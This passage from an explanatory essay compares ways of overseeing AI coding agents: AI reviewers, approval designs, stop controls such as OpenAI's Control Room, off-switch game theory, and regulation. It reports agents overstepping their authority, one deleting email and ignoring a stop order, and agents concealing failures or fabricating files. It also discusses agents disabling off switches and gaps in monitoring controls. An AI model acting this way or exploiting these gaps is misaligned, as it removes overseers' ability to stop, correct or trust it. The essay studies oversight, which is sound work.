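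### Deferring to a policy

With an AI reviewer, people mostly set the policy and a model applies it to each action. Often someone other than the user has written that policy. Anthropic supplies fixed instructions for interpreting actions and consent, plus default lists of what to trust, block and exempt. Users can change the lists, but those who don't are relying on Anthropic's idea of what is dangerous. In Codex, an employer's policy takes precedence over the user's.

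An AI reviewer may still block an action that the user has explicitly approved. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the AI reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, the reviewer should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These limits protect a company from careless employees, but they also mean that the agent defers to whoever controls the policy, who may not be the person giving it work.

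A written policy also has to produce consistent decisions. When Cursor's reviewer gave different answers to the same case on repeated runs, Gomes and McPeak usually traced the problem to a vague policy or prompt. Before the migration, the company could put the forty risky actions to the reviewer several times and rewrite any rule that produced mixed answers.

The reviewer can lose track of instructions given during the work. If the user writes "don't delete the old database until I've checked the website", auto mode should block the deletion until the user lifts the condition, even if the agent concludes that the website is fine. But the reviewer gets this instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations, which can remove the message. Rules in the settings avoid this problem. A deny rule blocks a matching command in every mode, and an ask rule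 sends it to a person even in auto mode.

For the migration, the company could write ask rules for the deletion, the website switch and any change to who can read the records, and leave the other requests to the AI reviewer. The rules match a command as written, so the company should have the agent run these steps as separate commands rather than inside a longer script. The merge would go to the AI reviewer, which has no access to information about the couples, so a person would still need to check the merged records before the website switch.

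## Which powers of control do people give up?

The ask rules for the migration let a person veto a few actions before they happen. People can also steer the agent while it works, stop it, and undo what it has done. A company that drops most of its approval requests gives up part of the veto. The effect on the other three powers depends on what the company builds instead.

| Arrangement | Veto | Steer | Stop | Undo |
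|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Every risky action | At every request | Agent halts at every request | Nothing extra |
| Plan-level approval | What the plan spells out | Before the work | Needs a separate control | Only if the plan provides for it |
| Batched checkpoint | The next stretch of work | At each checkpoint | Agent halts at each checkpoint | Recent work, if it is reversible |
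| Asynchronous sign-off | Until the commit point | At any time, at the price of rework | Needs a separate control | Provisional work, until the commit point |
| AI reviewer | A model decides, under a written policy | Model sends the agent to a safer route | Only after repeated refusals, in some products | Nothing extra |
| Review only at the end | None | None | Needs a separate control | Whatever is still reversible |

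Per-action approval lets a person veto any of the forty risky steps, though Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A person who approves a plan can strike out the deletion of the old database, which the plan lists, but not a merge rule that it omits. At a checkpoint they can hold back the website switch, but the merge has already run. Asynchronous sign-off preserves the veto until the commit point, unless the software treats silence as consent. With an AI reviewer, the person can veto only the actions that a rule sends to them. Someone who reviews only at the end can reject the result but can't prevent any of the actions that produced it.

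A company can also veto a class of actions in advance by withholding access. In *Approval is not oversight*, the software company Unless (2026) argues that only a limit like this, set beforehand and enforced by the system, counts as oversight, because people learn to treat permission prompts as a queue to clear. Such a limit doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert, but it is crude, because the migration agent needs write access to the customer records, and that access allows a faulty merge as well as a correct one.

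Steering means changing the agent's direction instead of just allowing or refusing a step. Per-action approval gives a person forty chances to steer, because they can explain each refusal. Plan-level approval moves most of the steering to the start. The person can still interrupt later, but nothing prompts them to. With checkpoints, a correction may arrive dozens of steps late. With asynchronous sign-off, it can arrive between any two steps, but the agent may have to redo work it did in the meantime. An AI reviewer can steer the agent away from a dangerous approach, but it can't supply a preference that nobody wrote down.

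None of the approval procedures makes an agent's actions reversible on its own. A plan can require a backup before the agent deletes anything, but only if someone thinks to include it. Reviewers at a checkpoint depend most on being able to undo actions, because the agent has already done everything they are judging. Undoing work is easiest with asynchronous sign-off, provided the agent has worked on a copy.

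### A stop button does not need approvals

People can stop an agent even if no one has been approving its actions. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs that run models across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), explains how OpenAI monitors and stops jobs. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of a job's model, and raise an alarm or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because recent permissions are cached, a delay OpenAI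 is trying to shorten. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks every request until the service returns.

The company in the example could drop all forty approval requests and still have a control like this. At the migration's pace of 24 seconds per step, the agent would complete one or two more steps before the halt took effect. An agent working four times as fast would complete about six, and one of those could be the deletion. The 35 seconds start only once a person or monitor has decided to intervene. Refusing further model output doesn't by itself cancel a command the database is already running.

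A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation, because a stop message that the agent has to read and interpret is just another instruction it can fail to follow. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until told. The agent apparently lost this instruction when it condensed a very large inbox to fit its working memory, and it began deleting mail. It continued after Yue told it to stop. Yue couldn't halt it by phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

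With per-action approval, the agent halts at its next risky step if the supervisor falls asleep. Under the other designs, it keeps running, at least until the next checkpoint or commit point. A stop button replaces this lost protection only if a person or a monitor is watching.

Stopping at the wrong moment can also do damage. If the agent halts after merging the customer records but before reattaching their orders, the database is in a worse state than if the job had finished or never started. The company needs a way to pause the agent at a safe point or undo the unfinished work, as well as a way to stop it immediately.

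### When is it worth letting a person decide?

As a company removes compulsory approvals, more depends on whether the agent chooses to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a rational agent has a reason to do so. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is most valuable to the person, but only the person knows how valuable the action is.

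If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because the person allows good actions and presses the off switch before harmful ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The person's decision then gives the robot useful information, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

That result assumes that asking is free. For an AI agent, it makes sense to add a deference cost and a reviewer who misses things. Suppose a risky action saves the company 10 minutes with a probability of 95 percent, and causes 40 minutes of repairs with a probability of 5 percent. Acting without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5 minutes on average. A perfect reviewer would allow the good actions and stop the bad ones, which raises the average to 9.5 minutes. Perfect review is therefore worth 2.0 minutes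 per action. If the reviewer catches only a share r of the bad actions, review is worth 2r. After subtracting the cost of asking, c, the agent should ask only if:

2r − c > 0

| Reviewer | Worth of the review | Net gain if asking costs 3 | Net gain if asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad action | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Catches 60 percent | 1.2 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| Catches 13.6 percent | 0.27 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

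A check that takes half a minute is worth making if the reviewer catches more than a quarter of the bad actions, but one that takes 3 minutes isn't worth making even if the reviewer is perfect.

These are roughly the delays in the migration. In the earlier comparison, a single request added 6.5 minutes. Approving a plan added 21 minutes and covered forty risky steps, or about half a minute each. With the values assumed here, an agent that weighed delays against benefits would have no reason to stop for 6.5 minutes before an ordinary risky step, but it could have a reason to submit a plan. Review that takes less time per step can thus preserve deference that slower review would make irrational. But if the reviewer skims the plan and catches only 13.6 percent of the bad steps, submitting and approving plans would lose the company slightly more time than it saved.

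Refusing a good action wastes 10 minutes, which further reduces the value of review. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreaching actions but also 6 percent of the necessary ones. At those rates, review saves about 0.6 minutes instead of 1.2, barely more than the half minute a check takes.

Sometimes the agent should neither take an action nor propose it. Suppose deleting the old database saves storage costs worth 10 minutes but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing damage worth 20,000 minutes. The expected loss is 20 minutes, twice the gain, so a reviewer would have to catch about half of the bad deletions before the action was worth proposing. If the company can't rely on that, the agent should leave the database alone.

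All this assumes that one number can express an action's value, that the agent and the company want the same thing, that a stopped action is worth exactly zero, and that each decision is independent of the others. It also assumes that people can stop an action before it does harm, which they can't do at a checkpoint after the merge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled imperfect people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They have a better than even chance of stopping a harmful action, and the chance rises with the harm. The testers who approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands don't fit this description, although they had nothing of their own to lose. A person who approves nearly everything gives the agent almost no information, so asking isn't worth even a small inconvenience.

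### An agent that is sure it is right

The main objection to relying on this argument is that real agents may not be uncertain in the required way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the robot is certain of what the person wants, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool knows it should drive there safely, and giving the toddler an off switch wouldn't help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person sends the robot information about their preferences. If the person is less than fully rational, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

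The migration agent resembles the car more than the uncertain robot. It assumes that one email address means one customer. If it estimates the chance of a harmful merge at 0.1 percent instead of the true 5 percent, it will value perfect review at 0.04 minutes, or about two and a half seconds, and any approval procedure would take longer than that. The agent would go ahead because it saw no reason to ask, not because it was trying to escape control.

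Language-model agents also don't necessarily weigh actions this way. Developers train them to complete tasks and follow instructions, but that doesn't guarantee they will estimate what a person would prefer and how likely they are to be wrong. In October 2026, according to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities found that in 19.2 percent of test runs, agents went beyond the authority their users had given them. Whatever the cause, those agents failed to defer when they should have.

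Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They acknowledge that in their game the person is the only source of information. With other sources available, a robot might disable the switch, find out more, and decide for itself. It would be harmless, and a good idea, for the migration agent to check whether records with the same address have different first names, but the game gives no assurance that an agent would limit itself to harmless ways of finding out more.

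This is a reason for the harness to enforce the most important requests. An ask rule for the website switch works no matter how confident the agent is.

### A request has to mean something

A later paper, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), includes the burden of asking in the game. An agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can correct an action only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave out any way to override an agent that doesn't ask, to represent situations where forcing an intervention is impossible or too burdensome.

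Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent benefits from acting alone more often, the person can't end up worse off as a result. One condition is that asking is a burden to the agent. Another is that the agent's and the person's incentives fit together in a specific way, which the paper treats as something designers have to build rather than expect. In a test on simulated tool-use tasks, one language model played the agent and another played the person. They learned to coordinate at risky moments, and safety violations fell. However, the model playing the person was trained for the role and probably paid attention more consistently than a busy engineer would.

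Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how the arrangement can fail even when both sides want the same outcome. A warehouse robot is about to snatch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is partly broken, but the operator can't see this. As far as the operator knows, the move has a 70 percent chance of being safe, with a payoff of 430, and a 30 percent chance of being hazardous, with a payoff of −840. The average is +49, so the operator would allow the move if asked. Asking would only reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and will probably bring the stack down into the aisle.

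The problem disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then knows to intervene whenever the robot asks. Because this policy has no downside when there is no hazard, Tong calculates an average gain of 96 over letting the robot always act. The operator's belief doesn't have to shift far, since stopping the robot becomes the better choice once the chance of a hazard exceeds 34 percent. Tong describes the same situation with a chief executive supervising a coding agent that has found a hidden bug.

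Per-action approval undermines this understanding. If the agent sends forty requests because forty commands match a list, the supervisor can't tell from the request to merge customers whether the agent noticed something odd. The supervisor has more reason to look closely when an agent asks only three times in four hours. Dropping routine requests may therefore make the remaining ones more useful, provided the agent recognises trouble.

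### Losses outside the table

A person can hold all four powers and still have little control, because the agent often chooses what that person sees. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricating files. They warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations and timing accordingly.

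Agents can influence people without hiding anything. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour in a judgement call, and the analysts went with that option 86 percent of the time. Because the choice was random, the option's merits can't explain the high rate of agreement. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but they are the decisions that steering is supposed to leave to people. An engineer who asks the migration agent how to define a duplicate customer may well adopt whatever definition it suggests.

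A reviewer who approves steps one at a time can also miss a harmful combination, as with the invoice rows that reached the auditor. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review partly because it lets people judge related actions together. But this helps only if the related steps fall into the same batch. If the agent copies real customer records into a test folder at step 50 and shares that folder with a contractor at step 300, someone who reviews the work every 40 steps would need a running list of where customer data has gone to catch this.

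Finished work is harder to reject than a proposal, even for a reviewer who judges it perfectly. Suppose changing a rule takes two minutes before a merge, but correcting it at the end of the job means repeating 90 minutes of work. If the flaw will cause about an hour of complaints, a sensible reviewer would insist on the correction at the start and accept the flaw at the end. Late review therefore lowers the standard work has to meet. Reluctance to waste effort may lower it further, but the nearest evidence Mitchell and colleagues offer is research on anchoring, which doesn't concern completed work.

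They argue more broadly that supervising agents weakens people's ability to supervise them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less they know about its current state when something goes wrong. Automation prepares people worst for the failures that most need them, because those failures are rare and difficult. An engineer who hasn't written a database script for two years may be able to stop the migration but not know how to repair a half-merged table.

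Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. If tired people approve confident summaries and tidy plans without reading them, training may, without anyone intending it, produce more confident summaries and tidier plans, which are even easier to approve.

The position paper reviews other research, some of it early or only loosely related. One study measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about engineers reviewing a migration. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The difference is real, but it isn't evidence of how quickly skills fade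 or whether practice restores them.

It is also unclear which approval design erodes reviewers' skills most. Clicking through forty prompts doesn't keep anyone's database skills fresh either. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI, rotating reviewers between tasks, and making sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval, all of which a company could do under any of the designs. They also suggest monitoring whether reviewers speed up or stop disagreeing, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

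### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents is the main evidence that people don't simply stop supervising agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code used fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions behind them.

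The designs in this comparison ask people to give up vetoes in exchange for the ability to steer and stop the agent. Knowing when to interrupt is a skill, and experienced users appear to use it more often than beginners do.

The figures don't show that this change made anyone safer. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so part of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of the shift towards automatic approval may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit them. People who persist through hundreds of sessions probably differ from those who try the product a few times. Users may also interrupt because they caught a dangerous command, or only because they changed their mind about a minor detail.

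Interrupting also requires somebody to be present, and a user who starts the migration at 10 p.m. can't interrupt anything until morning. Even the experienced users let about ten in eleven turns run to the end. The study also measured habits over months, while Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with the slower loss of expertise, so its findings and their concern could both be right.

### What the rules ask for

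The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came from a meeting in May and has over 100 contributors from 13 countries, doesn't ask people to approve every action. Its companion report on agents says this becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of work. It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Oversight can include approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and help from AI. The company can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

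The report is firmer about the other powers. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. Whoever runs the agent's environment is responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. The Consensus is a statement by researchers and companies, so it is not binding. Companies also can't promise to reverse every action, as a literal reading would require, because an email can't be recalled once someone has read it.

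Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output. The article doesn't require a prompt before each action, so approving a plan or a set of checkpoints could satisfy it. A team that sees every request but approves by reflex might fail to comply.

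Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that decides which customers can have a loan would probably be high-risk under the Act, but one that only moves their records between databases probably wouldn't be.
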